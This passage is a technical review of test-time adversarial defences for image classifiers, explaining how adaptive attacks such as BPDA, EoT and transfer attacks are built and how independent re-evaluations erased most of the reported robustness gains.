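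The reported results depend heavily on which attack is used. The reverse attack raised the best CIFAR-10 network's score from 60.22% to 67.79% under AutoAttack (7.6 points), but only from 62.30% to 64.64% under 50-step PGD (2.3 points). Mao and colleagues computed both attacks on the base model. Croce and colleagues point out that AutoAttack returns the original image when it cannot fool the model it is attacking. The defended system therefore received clean images for about 60% of the test set, so the AutoAttack result is weak evidence of its robustness. The same problem affects the AutoAttack results for Hedge Defense.

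In other tests, the gain under AutoAttack reached 11.9 points on photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet at 4/255, the gain was about 3 points under a 20-step Carlini-Wagner attack. A CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training went from 0% to 34.4%.

Mao and colleagues also tested an attack that keeps the contrastive loss low while raising the classification loss. The more weight they put on the contrastive loss, the less the defence helped. At a weight of 4, one network scored 60.80% without the defence and 60.81% with it. But this attack was weaker than plain PGD, which left the same network at 52.40% without the defence and 54.59% with it. They conclude that an attacker does best to ignore the defence. The test shows that one way of accounting for the defence fails, but it doesn't cover the more direct method of attacking the output of the 40-step search.

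### Retraining the model to separate two labels

Yan and Ng (2021), in *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks*, use an attack only to find out which labels are in contention. They leave the image as it is and change the model:

1. Record the base model's label for the input, $y'$.
2. Run an untargeted PGD attack from the input, within 8/255, to push the model away from $y'$. Call the attacked copy $x''$ and its label $y''$.
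3. If $y''$ equals $y'$, keep the base model's answer.
4. Otherwise, draw equal numbers of training images with labels $y'$ and $y''$, and briefly continue adversarial training on them.
5. Classify the original input with the retrained model.

They argue that if an attack pushed an image of a cat just over the boundary into "dog", a second attack will probably push it back, so the right label is likely either $y'$ or $y''$. Choosing between two labels is also easier than choosing among ten.

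Step 4 can use ordinary adversarial training. A faster version adds the same change, $\delta = x'' - x$, to every training image instead of attacking each one, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{u\sim D_{y'}}\big[L(\theta,\,u+\delta,\,y')\big] + \mathbb{E}_{u\sim D_{y''}}\big[L(\theta,\,u+\delta,\,y'')\big]$$

over the model's parameters $\theta$, where $D_{y'}$ and $D_{y''}$ are the training images with the two labels.

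Perfect retraining would give a model that separates the two classes even under attack. It would correct a cat misclassified as a dog if "cat" was one of the two labels and what the model learned from the training images applied to this picture. If the second attack had found "frog" instead, the model would learn to separate dogs from frogs, and the cat would most likely stay misclassified. This happens near points where three labels meet.

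On CIFAR-10, the pair included the true label for 87% of images. This counts all the images that the base model already got right, about 47% of the total. For the images it got wrong, the second attack found the true label roughly three times in four.

The gains in accuracy looked large. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 64.5% for a network trained with a fast one-step form of adversarial training, and from 47.4% to 54.9% for a network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues.

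Yan and Ng tested the model on the same attacked images before and after retraining. The attacker had fitted those images to the old parameters, so almost any change to the parameters might spoil the attack. Their own comparison is some evidence for this. Continued training on images of all ten labels, which uses no information about the input, still raised accuracy from 46.8% to 57.9%, more than 60% of the full gain. Using the predicted label and a randomly chosen one gave 52.0%.

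They hoped that retraining would also make the model unpredictable to an attacker. But when they retrained twice for the same input, the exact gradients of the two models had different signs for only 8.7% of pixel values, so the gradients are fairly consistent for an attacker who can compute them. Two methods that estimate gradients from queries gave much less consistent results, with signs that differed about half the time.

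Even the faster version is slow, taking 7.75 seconds per image compared with less than 0.002 seconds for the base model. Yan and Ng suggest using it where a delay is acceptable, such as checking uploaded identity documents.

The table compares what each defence uses and what it needs in order to correct an error.

| Defence | Objective | Label information used | Assumption that must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
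| Anti-adversary layer | Raise confidence in the predicted label | The predicted label | The prediction is already right, so an exact version corrects nothing |
| Hedge Defense | Raise the loss summed over all labels | All labels, treated equally | Wrong labels give way more easily than the right one |
| Reverse attack | Lower the contrastive loss | None | Nearby images whose views match also get the right label |
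| Adaptive modelling | Find a rival label, then retrain the model to separate the two | The predicted label and its rival | One of the two is right, and retraining helps on this particular input |

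## How does an attacker who knows the defence adapt?

An attacker who knows about the search doesn't need the base model to misclassify the image they submit. They need it to misclassify the point where the search ends. Write $S(x')$ for the point that the search returns when it receives $x'$. The attacker wants a change $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max_i F\big(S(x+\delta)\big)_i \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta .$$

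Since $S$ is an optimisation, the attacker has to solve one optimisation nested inside another. Each time they try a new change, the defence runs a new search from the changed image. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) describe the same problem in defences that clean an image by optimisation, and insist that the attack must target the cleaning and the classifier together.

### When the attack succeeds

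Take the Most Confident Neighbor search and suppose that it always finds the most confident point. The highest probability that label $i$ reaches within the search radius is

$$C_i(x') = \max_{\|z-x'\|\le\xi} F(z)_i .$$

The defence outputs the label with the largest $C_i$. Ties aside, the attack therefore succeeds exactly when some wrong label $c$ satisfies

$$C_c(x') > C_y(x').$$

An attacker facing only the base model needs a misclassified point within $\eta$ of the clean image, whatever the model's confidence there. The defence may make an unconfident error useless, because its search can move from there to a more confident point with the right label. But the attacker may now be able to use a confident error $w$ anywhere within $\eta+\xi$ of the clean image. To bring $w$ within the search's range, the attacker takes the change from the clean image to $w$ and clips each entry to $[-\eta,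 \eta]$. Adding the clipped change to the clean image gives the search a starting point at most $\xi$ from $w$.

The wrong label's probability at $w$ must also exceed the right label's probability at every point the search can reach. If $\xi \ge \eta$, those points include the clean image, so the wrong label's probability at $w$ must be higher than the right label's probability on that image.

The extra distance can make a large difference. In the 2018 rejection test by Wu and colleagues, doubling the radius from 0.015 to 0.030 let PGD find an error with at least 0.95 confidence for about nine times as many images.

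### An example in one dimension

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image is a single number and the classifier has two labels. The clean input is at 0, where the correct label has a probability of 0.95. This probability falls slowly to the left of 0, and to the right it falls linearly to 0.5 at the boundary, 0.020. Past the boundary, the wrong label's probability rises linearly to a peak of 0.99 at 0.035. Both radii are 0.020.

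| Submitted input | Base model | Range searched | Highest probability, right label | Highest probability, wrong label | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | −0.020 to 0.020 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Right |
| 0.010 | Right | −0.010 to 0.030 | 0.95 | 0.83 | Right |
| 0.018 | Right | −0.002 to 0.038 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Wrong |

The attacker can move the input up to the boundary but not past it, so the base model alone is safe at this radius. When the search is added, any input from about 0.014 to 0.020 gets the wrong label.

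A smaller search radius would not necessarily help. With $\xi = 0.010$ and an input at 0.019, the search covers 0.009 to 0.029. The clean input is out of range, and the wrong label wins 0.79 to 0.75. The defence with $\xi = 0.020$ would be safe if the wrong label's peak were only 0.90, because the clean input's 0.95 would always be within range.

### Why the gradient may not help

PGD needs the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the submitted image. Some defences make this gradient useless although adversarial examples still exist, which is known as gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three causes in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and a search can involve all of them:

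- **Shattered gradients** come from steps that have no useful derivative, such as taking the sign of a number.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from random choices, such as a random starting point. The gradient from one run may not suit the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of network evaluations. The gradient through the chain is a product of many factors, which can end up close to zero or enormous.

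Even a perfect search can leave the attacker without a useful gradient. In the example, the search returns 0 for every input from 0 to just under 0.014, and the loss on the right label at 0 is 0.05. At about 0.014, the returned point jumps to 0.034 and the loss to about 3. An attacker who measures the loss only at the returned point therefore sees no change until the attack has worked.

The scores the search compares are more informative. With the input at 0.010, the wrong label's best score is 0.83 and rises steadily as the input moves right, while the correct label's best score stays at 0.95. The attacker can therefore choose a wrong label $c$ and try to increase $C_c(x') - C_y(x')$, then repeat this for the other wrong labels.

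Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call this difference a consistent loss, meaning that a higher value always makes a stronger attack. One of the thirteen defences they studied has a separate detector for each label and outputs the label whose detector gives the highest score. Its developers had tested it with an attack that raised the highest score among the wrong labels. Such an attack can raise every score equally, which leaves the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong label in turn and pushed its score above the others, which cut robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

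Pesso and colleagues tested their defence with an adaptive attack that uses an inconsistent loss. The attack maximises $-\log(p_y/\sum_j p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the score for label $j$ and $y$ is the right label. Suppose the right label scores 0.6. If nine wrong labels score 0.5 each, the loss is 2.14 and the defence answers correctly. If one wrong label scores 0.7 and the rest score zero, the loss is only 0.77, but the defence answers wrongly. The attack would therefore choose the first image over the second, even though only the second fools the defence.

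Evaluators can look for signs of masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues advise suspicion when a one-step attack beats one with many steps, when an attack without access to the model beats one with full access, or when random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss. Accuracy should also fall as the attack radius grows, and reach zero once the attacker may change the image without limit.

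This last sign appeared in the results for CLIPure, a 2025 defence that adjusts CLIP's internal representation of an image before classifying it. One version scored 65.9% on photographs of cars at an attack radius of 2/255 and 66.3% at 4/255. Its developers first attributed this to randomness, but an appendix to *CLIPure* now traces it to an error in how their attack computed gradients.

### Attacks that avoid the search's gradient

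The simplest adaptation is to make the base model as confident as possible in a wrong label. If the attack stops just past the decision boundary, a short search can undo the error.

Athalye and colleagues propose a more general method, reparameterisation, for defences that contain an optimisation loop. The attacker looks only among inputs that the defence returns unchanged. For the Nearest Confident Neighbor search, these are the inputs that already meet the confidence threshold.

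The success condition suggests that an attacker could also search beyond $\eta$. They could run targeted PGD on the base model with a radius of $\eta+\xi$ to find a confident error, then shrink the perturbation to $\eta$ and submit the result. If the defence's search were perfect, its candidates would include that error, but a real search might miss it, so the attacker would need to test the result on the complete defence.

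All of these can be transfer attacks, which need no gradient through the search. Croce and colleagues recommend transfer attacks for every defence that optimises at test time, and suggest other published robust models as further sources. They also advise evaluators to submit attacks to the defence even if they failed on the base model. In the one-dimensional example, PGD on the base model pushes the input to 0.020, where it reaches the boundary without crossing it, and the defence then gives it the wrong label. AutoAttack would submit the clean input instead, so the defence would appear robust on this example.

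A transfer attack may miss errors that only the defence's search creates, because it uses no output from the search. An attack that queries the complete system, such as RayS or Square Attack, can find them. Masked gradients can't stop RayS or Square Attack, but randomness can. If the same image gets different answers on different queries, the attacker can't tell whether the last change helped. Tramèr and colleagues note that such attacks do poorly against randomised defences.

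If the defence searches only when a detector flags the image, the attacker can also try to avoid the detector.

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a detector that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2019. It rejects an input if random noise changes the model's probabilities too much, or if the detector's own attack needs too many steps to change the label. The two tests conflict, since an input far from the decision boundary tends to pass the first and fail the second. Hu and colleagues tested the detector with an attack that combined four loss terms and used BPDA for two of them.

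Tramèr and colleagues replaced this with a much simpler procedure. They used 100 steps of PGD to make one adversarial image that the classifier mislabelled with very high confidence, then searched the straight line between it and the clean image for a point that passed both tests. If a point withstood the noise but was too far from the boundary, they moved closer to the boundary, and if it was close enough but failed the noise test, they moved away. This binary search never differentiates through the detector's inner attack, yet it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with no detections.

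### Replacing the search's gradient

BPDA lets the attacker run the real search but avoid differentiating it. In its simplest form, it computes the gradient as if the search had returned its input unchanged:

$$\nabla_{x'} L\big(S(x'),y\big) \approx \nabla_z L(z,y)\Big|_{z=S(x')} .$$

At each attack step, the attacker runs the search from the current image $x'$, computes the gradient at the end point $S(x')$, and uses that gradient to update $x'$. This avoids differentiating through the search, which has steps without a derivative and would produce a long chain of factors. The usual justification is that the search moves the image only slightly, so $S(x')\approx x'$. However, two functions with similar values can have very different slopes, so the approximation sometimes fails. Athalye and colleagues add that the attack often needs more steps because each one is slightly inaccurate.

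If the search is perfect and a single point attains each label's best score, the identity gives the exact gradient of that score. The best point for label $c$ is $x'+u$, where $u$ is the change made by the search. Since $u$ is the best allowed change, adjusting it slightly can't raise the score to first order. This leaves only the direct effect of moving $x'$, which the identity captures. BPDA therefore suits an attack on the difference between two labels' scores better than an attack on the loss at the returned point.

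The approximation tends to get worse as the search gets longer. Croce and colleagues met this problem in a defence that runs five steps of PGD at each of eleven search radii and keeps the best result. They averaged the gradients at the points $z^0,\dots,z^K$ along the search path:

$$g = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\nabla_z L(z,y)\Big|_{z=z^k}.$$

This pushes the whole path toward a wrong label, so the attack depends less on how the final point responds.

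An attacker can also construct the attack against a version of the defence with a shorter search, then use the result against the full defence. Against Hedge Defense, Croce and colleagues used 5 search steps instead of 20 while constructing the attack. They combined this with BPDA and averaged over 4 random starts, so each attack step took 20 search steps instead of 80. Over 250 attack steps, this saved 15,000 search steps per image.

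For defences based on diffusion models, approximating the defence with a shortened version of its denoising process can be far more effective than approximating it with the identity. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the long denoising process with one of fewer steps and differentiated through it directly. This reduced one defence's robust accuracy to 24.06%, compared with 75.59% under BPDA. Developers of such defences had treated BPDA as the strongest available attack because computing full gradients took too much memory.

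An attacker can also train a network to imitate the defence, then use that network's gradient. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, did this for defences that compress and rebuild an image. Their two strongest attacks used the trained imitation and direct gradients through the defence. On ImageNet at 8/255, one compression model still kept 21% accuracy when set to produce realistic images and 9% when set to produce less realistic ones. Räber and colleagues argue that masked gradients don't explain the difference. However, they ran PGD for only 10 steps by default, so a longer attack might lower both figures.

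EoT deals with randomness. If $r$ stands for the random choices of the defence and $S_r$ for the resulting search, the attacker averages the gradient over $n$ runs:

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(S_r(x'),y)\big] \approx \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_{x'}L\big(S_{r_j}(x'),y\big).$$

Repeating the whole attack from several starting points usually can't replace averaging the gradient over many random runs, because each step still follows the gradient of a single run. Tramèr and colleagues showed this on a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. The defence kept 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against BPDA alone, but only 15% when the attack averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step.

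The averaging multiplies an already large amount of computation. One run of the 2018 search by Wu and colleagues takes 5,000 gradient steps on a CIFAR-10 image, so a 100-step attack would take 500,000 even without averaging. Evaluators still limit their tests for this reason. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a paper on recognising fake speech, limits its adaptive attack to 20 steps with 8 random runs each, and leaves out one competing defence because it requires too much computation. But Athalye and colleagues point out that two defences that fail equally often are equally robust, even if one takes a second to defeat and the other takes ten.

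### Differentiating through the search

The attacker can also compute the search's own gradient. Suppose the search takes one plain gradient step toward label $c$:

$$z = x' - \alpha\,\nabla L(x',c).$$

Differentiating with respect to $x'$ gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x'} = I - \alpha H, \qquad H=\nabla^2 L(x',c).$$

The identity $I$ means that moving the input moves the end point by the same amount. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the search's gradient changes as the input moves. If $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss at $z$, its gradient at the submitted image is

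$$g - \alpha H g .$$

BPDA with the identity keeps $g$ and drops $\alpha Hg$.

A search with more steps has one factor $I-\alpha H$ per step, and the attacker multiplies these factors together. If each step shrinks the gradient in some direction to 0.9 of its size, 20 steps leave 12% of it and 500 leave about $10^{-23}$ of it. If each step stretches it to 1.1 times its size, 500 steps multiply it by about $5\times10^{20}$.

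PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a one-step search becomes

$$z = x' - \xi\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla L(x',c).$$

A small change in the input usually leaves every sign unchanged, so the derivative of the sign is zero almost everywhere. The Hessian term then disappears, and the exact derivative for this search is the identity, $\partial z/\partial x' = I$, almost everywhere. The same holds for many-step PGD, as long as no pixel reaches the darkest or brightest possible value, because the search's starting point and limits both move with the input.

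But this exact derivative is valid only until a sign flips. A 500-step search on a CIFAR-10 image computes about 1.5 million signs per label, and a change in any of them can send the search somewhere else. The attacker can't learn about these jumps from the gradient.

The defence by Pesso and colleagues takes a single sign step toward each label. They derived its Hessian term, but concluded that the Hessian is too hard to compute for neural networks and that their attack with the identity is therefore the only workable gradient-based adaptive attack.

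This would be a serious obstacle if the attacker had to write out the whole Hessian. It has about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 23 billion for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. But the attacker needs only the product $Hg$, which has as many entries as the image. Two extra gradients are enough to estimate it:

$$Hg \approx \frac{\nabla L(x'+hg,\,c)-\nabla L(x'-hg,\,c)}{2h}$$

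for a small number $h$. Automatic differentiation can compute the product exactly at a similar cost, by treating $g$ as fixed and differentiating the single number $g\cdot\nabla L(x',c)$. With ten labels, the attack by Pesso and colleagues already computes about 20 gradients per step, one per label for the search and one per label for the resulting score. Ten Hessian products would add about 20 more, roughly doubling the time.

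The sign function is a better argument for their position, because it removes the Hessian term no matter how easily the attacker can compute it. To restore the term, the attacker has to replace the sign with a smooth function on the backward pass, which is again a form of BPDA. Pesso and colleagues considered tanh, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1, but rejected it because the gradient's entries vary so much in size that tanh would be nearly flat for many of them. An attacker could reduce this problem by dividing each image's gradient entries by their median size. At least half would then lie between −1 and 1, where the slope of tanh is never below 0.42. Only an experiment could show whether this would work better than the identity.

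The Hessian term probably matters most when the base model is unsure. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output either their input or zero, so their logits are linear in the image except where a unit switches on or off. The curvature of the loss therefore comes from the softmax, and it shrinks as one label's probability approaches 1. Adversarially trained networks are less confident than ordinary ones, so they leave more curvature for an attacker to use.

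Differentiating through a longer search takes more memory, because automatic differentiation normally stores the intermediate results of every step. The attacker can save memory by storing only the image at each step and recomputing the rest. Du and colleagues computed exact gradients through a complete diffusion defence in 2026, so a long search doesn't rule out computing exact gradients.

An evaluator can easily lose the gradient by accident, as happened with CLIPure. Its search takes ten plain gradient steps, with no sign function to block the Hessian. But PyTorch, the library CLIPure's developers used, treats a gradient computed inside the defence as a constant unless the programmer asks for second derivatives, and the attack still runs without an error message. Wesego and Rooshenas switched second derivatives on and reran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The robust accuracy of CLIPure's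 two versions fell from the reported 91.1% and 88.0% to 0%.

The developers' correction suggests that the missing Hessian term was not the whole problem. BPDA, which keeps only the identity term, reduces the second version to 0.1%, according to the appendix in *CLIPure*. If the original attack had lost only the Hessian term, it would have used the same derivative as BPDA and should also have succeeded. The appendix describes the gradient as stopping at the search's output, which would have removed the identity term as well. A table there still lists 94.6% for the second version under BPDA with EoT, apparently left over from the earlier evaluation.

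Wesego and Rooshenas's own defence, which searches with a diffusion model, did better, but the result depends on the attack. One version kept 88.9% accuracy under BPDA and 88.3% under PGD with a one-step approximation of the search's gradient, both with EoT. AutoAttack with gradients through the full search lowered its accuracy to 71.1% on a sample of 128 images. This test changed both the attack and the gradient, so the gradient may not account for the whole drop. Another version, which adds a model of typical adversarial changes, stayed at about 87% under both the one-step approximation and the full-search attack.

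## What was left when outside evaluators attacked these defences?

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that optimise at test time, and none made its base model significantly more robust. Some made the base model easier to fool, and all made it slower.

The tests used CIFAR-10, mostly with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and assumed an attacker who knows the whole defence. Three figures matter for each defence: the robust accuracy its developers had reported, the accuracy that remained under the new attacks, and the robust accuracy of the base model alone. If the defended system and its base model both score 60% under attack, the defence has added no robustness.

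Five of the nine defences alter the input by gradient search: Hedge Defense, the anti-adversary layer, the reverse attack, self-supervised purification and AID-Purifier. Self-supervised purification, from Shi and colleagues, changes the image to lower a loss that needs no class labels. AID-Purifier, from Hwang and colleagues, trains a second network to tell attacked images from clean ones, then changes the input until that network classifies it as clean.

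| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Base model alone | Change from base model, re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | −2.0 |
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 0.0 |
| Reverse attack | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | −1.0 |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | +3.7 |
| AID-Purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | −5.5 |

Only self-supervised purification shows a gain, and its base model has no robustness of its own. It still misclassifies 96 out of 100 attacked images, so it is of little use, especially when the other four base models score between 49% and 67% without any search.

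The first two figures for the anti-adversary layer come from different networks. Alfarra and colleagues measured 79.21% on a network that scores 60.53% without the layer, while the base model in the re-test scores 66.6%. The fair comparison is between the two figures of 66.6%.

A loss of one or two points could be misleading if the evaluators had attacked the base model less thoroughly than the defended system. For Hedge Defense, most of the 2-point loss is probably real, because extra attacks hardly lower the base model's score. In earlier tests by Wu, Pan and colleagues, the base model scored 63.24% against AutoAttack and 63.22% when an image counted as correct only if none of nine attacks could fool the model on it.

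### How AutoAttack came to look weak

As noted for the reverse attack, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails. This is harmless if the evaluator attacks and scores the same model, but in a transfer attack the defended system receives the original image whenever the attack failed on the base model.

The tests of Hedge Defense show how much this matters. The table gives the accuracy that Wu, Pan and colleagues measured on the network that produced the reported 65.7%. They computed every attack on the base model.

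| Attack | Base model | With random noise | With Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 66.59% | 66.58% | 69.04% |
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss | 64.46% | 68.08% | 76.18% |
| FAB | 63.77% | 75.54% | 80.15% |
| Square Attack | 69.07% | 75.30% | 81.11% |
| AutoAttack | 63.24% | 64.80% | 70.07% |
| Any of the nine attacks | 63.22% | 63.08% | 65.70% |

AutoAttack is the strongest single attack on the base model, more than three points ahead of PGD, but PGD is a point stronger against Hedge Defense. Unlike AutoAttack, PGD returns its last image even if that image hasn't changed the label.

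Most of the 70.07% accuracy under AutoAttack comes from clean images. The base model withstood AutoAttack on 63.24% of the test set, so the defended system saw those images unaltered. Hedge Defense lowers accuracy on clean images by only 0.32 points, so it must have classified nearly all of them correctly. That leaves about 7 points from images that AutoAttack had altered. The score gives some evidence of how well the defence corrects existing errors, but almost none about the new errors an attacker could cause.

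Croce and colleagues avoid the problem by having the attack return the highest-loss image it found, even if the base model still classifies that image correctly. Such images tend to lie close to a decision boundary, where the defence's own search can push them across it.

When an image counts as lost if any of the nine attacks succeeds, the apparent gain shrinks from almost 7 points under AutoAttack to 2.5, because PGD succeeds on some images where the base model had resisted attack. Only attacks on the complete system turned the gain into a loss.

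### Why Hedge Defense passed its own checks

Wu, Pan and colleagues asked in their paper whether the defence's apparent success might be an illusion, and gave several reasons to think otherwise. One was that worst-case accuracy over the nine attacks rose on all 25 adversarially trained networks they tried, by between 0.9 and 5.4 points. But all 25 results came from the same nine attacks, so any weakness those attacks can't expose would go undetected on every network.

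They also checked for the warning signs of masked gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had listed, and found none. On one network, for instance, accuracy was 58.99% under PGD and 68.21% under the weaker one-step attack. Attacks with access to the model were more effective than attacks without it, and attacks with no limit on how much they could change the input always succeeded.

These results offer limited reassurance because the comparisons relied on attacks computed on the base model, whose gradients Hedge Defense leaves unchanged. A check for masked gradients can only reveal a problem if the attack is run against the model with the defence in place.

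Wu, Pan and colleagues also attacked the complete system. Their first attempt added one defensive step after each attacking step. It worked so badly that accuracy rose above 80%, and they concluded that a defence should not interfere while the attacker computes an image. Taken strictly, this rule would permit only attacks that ignore the defence. A poorly designed adaptive attack is a reason to look for a better one, since an attacker can use whichever works.

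Their second attempt, the adaptive attack mentioned earlier, used BPDA with the identity and left the defended network of Carmon and colleagues with 65.78% accuracy. The nine attacks on the base model, which didn't take the defence into account, had together already lowered that accuracy to 63.10%, so the adaptive attack alone found fewer errors. Adding it to the other nine might have lowered the worst-case accuracy further, but they reported its result separately. They calculated a gain of 2.61 points by subtracting the base model's accuracy under PGD, 63.17%, from 65.78%. The base model's worst-case accuracy was 60.08%.

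Croce and colleagues used the same substitute for the gradient in their attack, with the refinements already described. BPDA therefore seems to have failed earlier more because of how Wu, Pan and colleagues ran it than because of the defence.

### What went wrong for the other four

The anti-adversary layer's gain came from the flattened loss described earlier, which made AutoAttack miss adversarial images when it attacked the complete system. The gain disappeared when evaluators gave the complete system the images that fool the base model.

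The AutoAttack results for the reverse attack had the clean-image problem, and the one adaptive attack was weaker than plain PGD. When re-tested, the defended model scored a point below the base model, so an attacker could do better than ignoring the defence, which Mao and colleagues had concluded was the best strategy.

Self-supervised purification, the defence with eleven search radii, fell the most, from 51.0% to 3.7%. Croce and colleagues attacked it by averaging gradients along the search path. The base model scores 0.0%, so the defence had depended entirely on the attacker failing to get past the search.

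AID-Purifier is the clearest case of a search that does harm. Its re-tested score is 5.5 points below its base model's, so on at least 5.5% of the test images the base model withstood every attack and the defended system did not. The original evaluation missed these errors because they occur only when the purifier is running. An attack on the classifier alone does not search for them, and neither does a test that returns the clean image whenever the classifier withstands the attack.

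The same reasoning applies to the 2 points that Hedge Defense lost and the 1 point that the reverse attack lost. In each case the search gave the attacker new ways to cause errors, as in the one-dimensional example, where the base model was safe and the defended system was not.

### What evaluators should do instead

Croce and colleagues extend an existing checklist for testing defences with steps for those that optimise at test time. The main ones follow from the failures above:

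- Measure the base model's robust accuracy with strong attacks and report it beside the defended system's.
- Transfer attacks from the base model and from other robust models, and submit the highest-loss image even where the attack failed.
- Attack the complete system, using BPDA and EoT where needed.

The first two steps take little effort. Together they would have immediately shown that the anti-adversary layer's gain was illusory, and they would have reduced the apparent gains of several other defences.

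Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, apply this advice to their own defence. They count the defence as failing on an image if any of nine attacks succeeds. Three run on the complete system: AutoAttack, the label-only attack RayS, and a version of PGD that averages over 20 random runs. The other six transfer from the base model, and four of those return the highest-loss image.

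Their own defence predicts a label, then classifies the image again using mainly the neurons that matter most for that label, without searching for a new image. In its simplest form, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.17% to 59.00%. That gain disappeared under all nine attacks in the protocol, where the defence scored 56.12%, exactly the same as the base model. If the first prediction is wrong, the second pass reinforces the error, which is the same problem that undid the anti-adversary layer.

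Kulkarni and Weng then added random noise before the first prediction. The gain under AutoAttack grew to 4.1 points, of which 1.3 remained under the full set of attacks. When they ranked the neurons differently, 1.8 points remained. These gains are small but much more believable than most of those above. However, Kulkarni and Weng were testing their own defence, and an outsider might find an attack that removes the gains.

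### Later tests of the same defences

Kulkarni and Weng also ran their nine attacks on Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary layer. They used the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images and three adversarially trained networks. Two are small networks trained with methods called OAAT and DAJAT, and the third is larger and trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).

| Base model | Alone | With Hedge Defense | Change | With anti-adversary layer | Change |
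|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAAT | 51.01% | 50.68% | −0.33 | 51.00% | −0.01 |
| DAJAT | 52.45% | 52.55% | +0.10 | 52.45% | 0.00 |
| AWP | 56.12% | 55.72% | −0.40 | 56.11% | −0.01 |

Hedge Defense lowers robust accuracy on two networks and raises it on the third, DAJAT, by a net 10 images out of 10,000, or 0.1 points. That gain could easily be noise, because the defence starts each search from a random point and its developers found that results vary by roughly 0.1 points between runs. On clean images, Hedge Defense lowers accuracy by 0.3 to 1.2 points. The anti-adversary layer changes the number of correctly classified images by at most one, as one would expect from a layer that almost never changes the predicted label.

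Wu, Pan and colleagues appear to have tested the same AWP network as the later evaluation, since the clean accuracy is 85.36% in both, so the results can be compared directly. They found that Hedge Defense raised the network's accuracy by 7.3 points under AutoAttack and by 2.6 points under the worst of nine attacks. In the later test, the defence lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Both groups used nine attacks, so the number of attacks can't explain the difference. The later test differed in that it ran some attacks on the defended system and no longer returned the clean image when an attack failed.

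The losses are smaller than the 2 points that Croce and colleagues found. The two studies tested different networks, and Croce and colleagues designed their attack specifically for Hedge Defense, while Kulkarni and Weng chose a set of attacks that would suit many defences. An attack tailored to Hedge Defense might lower Kulkarni and Weng's figures further.

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, tested the anti-adversary layer on two other networks. Adding the layer slightly lowered accuracy under AutoAttack on both, from 59.53% to 58.70% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.08% to 30.10% on CIFAR-100. This agrees with the other re-tests but is hard to reconcile with the gains of about 19 and 11 points that Alfarra and colleagues had found with the same suite of attacks. The layer's step size is unlikely to explain the difference, since Alfarra and colleagues saw gains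 of at least 10 points at every step size from 8/255 to 0.3. The two groups may have set up the attack differently.

Singh and colleagues, like Kulkarni and Weng, were promoting a rival method, so both groups had a reason to want the older defences to look weak. But their results are in the same direction as those of Croce and colleagues, and the anti-adversary result follows from how the layer works.

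The rival method of Singh and colleagues adjusts the last layer of the network once, before any test image arrives, to keep the features that are hardest to disturb. On the CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.53% to 60.72%, with no search and no extra time per image. Under PGD at 8/255, it also did better on three of four networks than a version that recomputes the adjustment from the test images. Singh and colleagues therefore ask whether adapting to individual inputs is necessary. Four networks are too few to settle that, but the fixed adjustment is a useful baseline that a search taking dozens of gradient steps ought to beat.

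### Is the approach still worth pursuing?

Croce and colleagues call their results disappointing but still consider test-time defences a promising area of research. They suggest that such a defence could make attacks require more computation, even if it can't prevent them. Wesego and Rooshenas, who reduced CLIPure's accuracy to 0%, similarly argue that their result doesn't rule out every defence that optimises at test time. They say developers must demonstrate robustness against attacks that follow every step of the optimisation.

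*Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) aims to make attacks slow, and reports the time needed to break the defence alongside accuracy. Slowing an attack protects only against attackers who stop before it succeeds. *ADBM* (2024) tested DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model. The evaluation took a great deal of computation when DiffPure used many denoising steps, but once the attack was thorough enough, the number of steps made no significant difference to robustness. *ADBM* therefore advises against adding steps just to complicate the attack. With only five steps, the evaluation took about as much computation as AutoAttack, so a shorter defence is also easier for outsiders to test.

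Attackers may not need to compute a new attack for each defence either. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) ran a simple PGD attack with EoT through one stand-in diffusion model, then used the resulting images against a family of diffusion-based defences at 4/255. The images transferred across the family and did more damage than four attacks designed specifically for such defences. Each image took 2.3 minutes to produce, about as long as with most of the other adaptive attacks. Transfer attacks can therefore be built on a different defence as well as on an undefended classifier.

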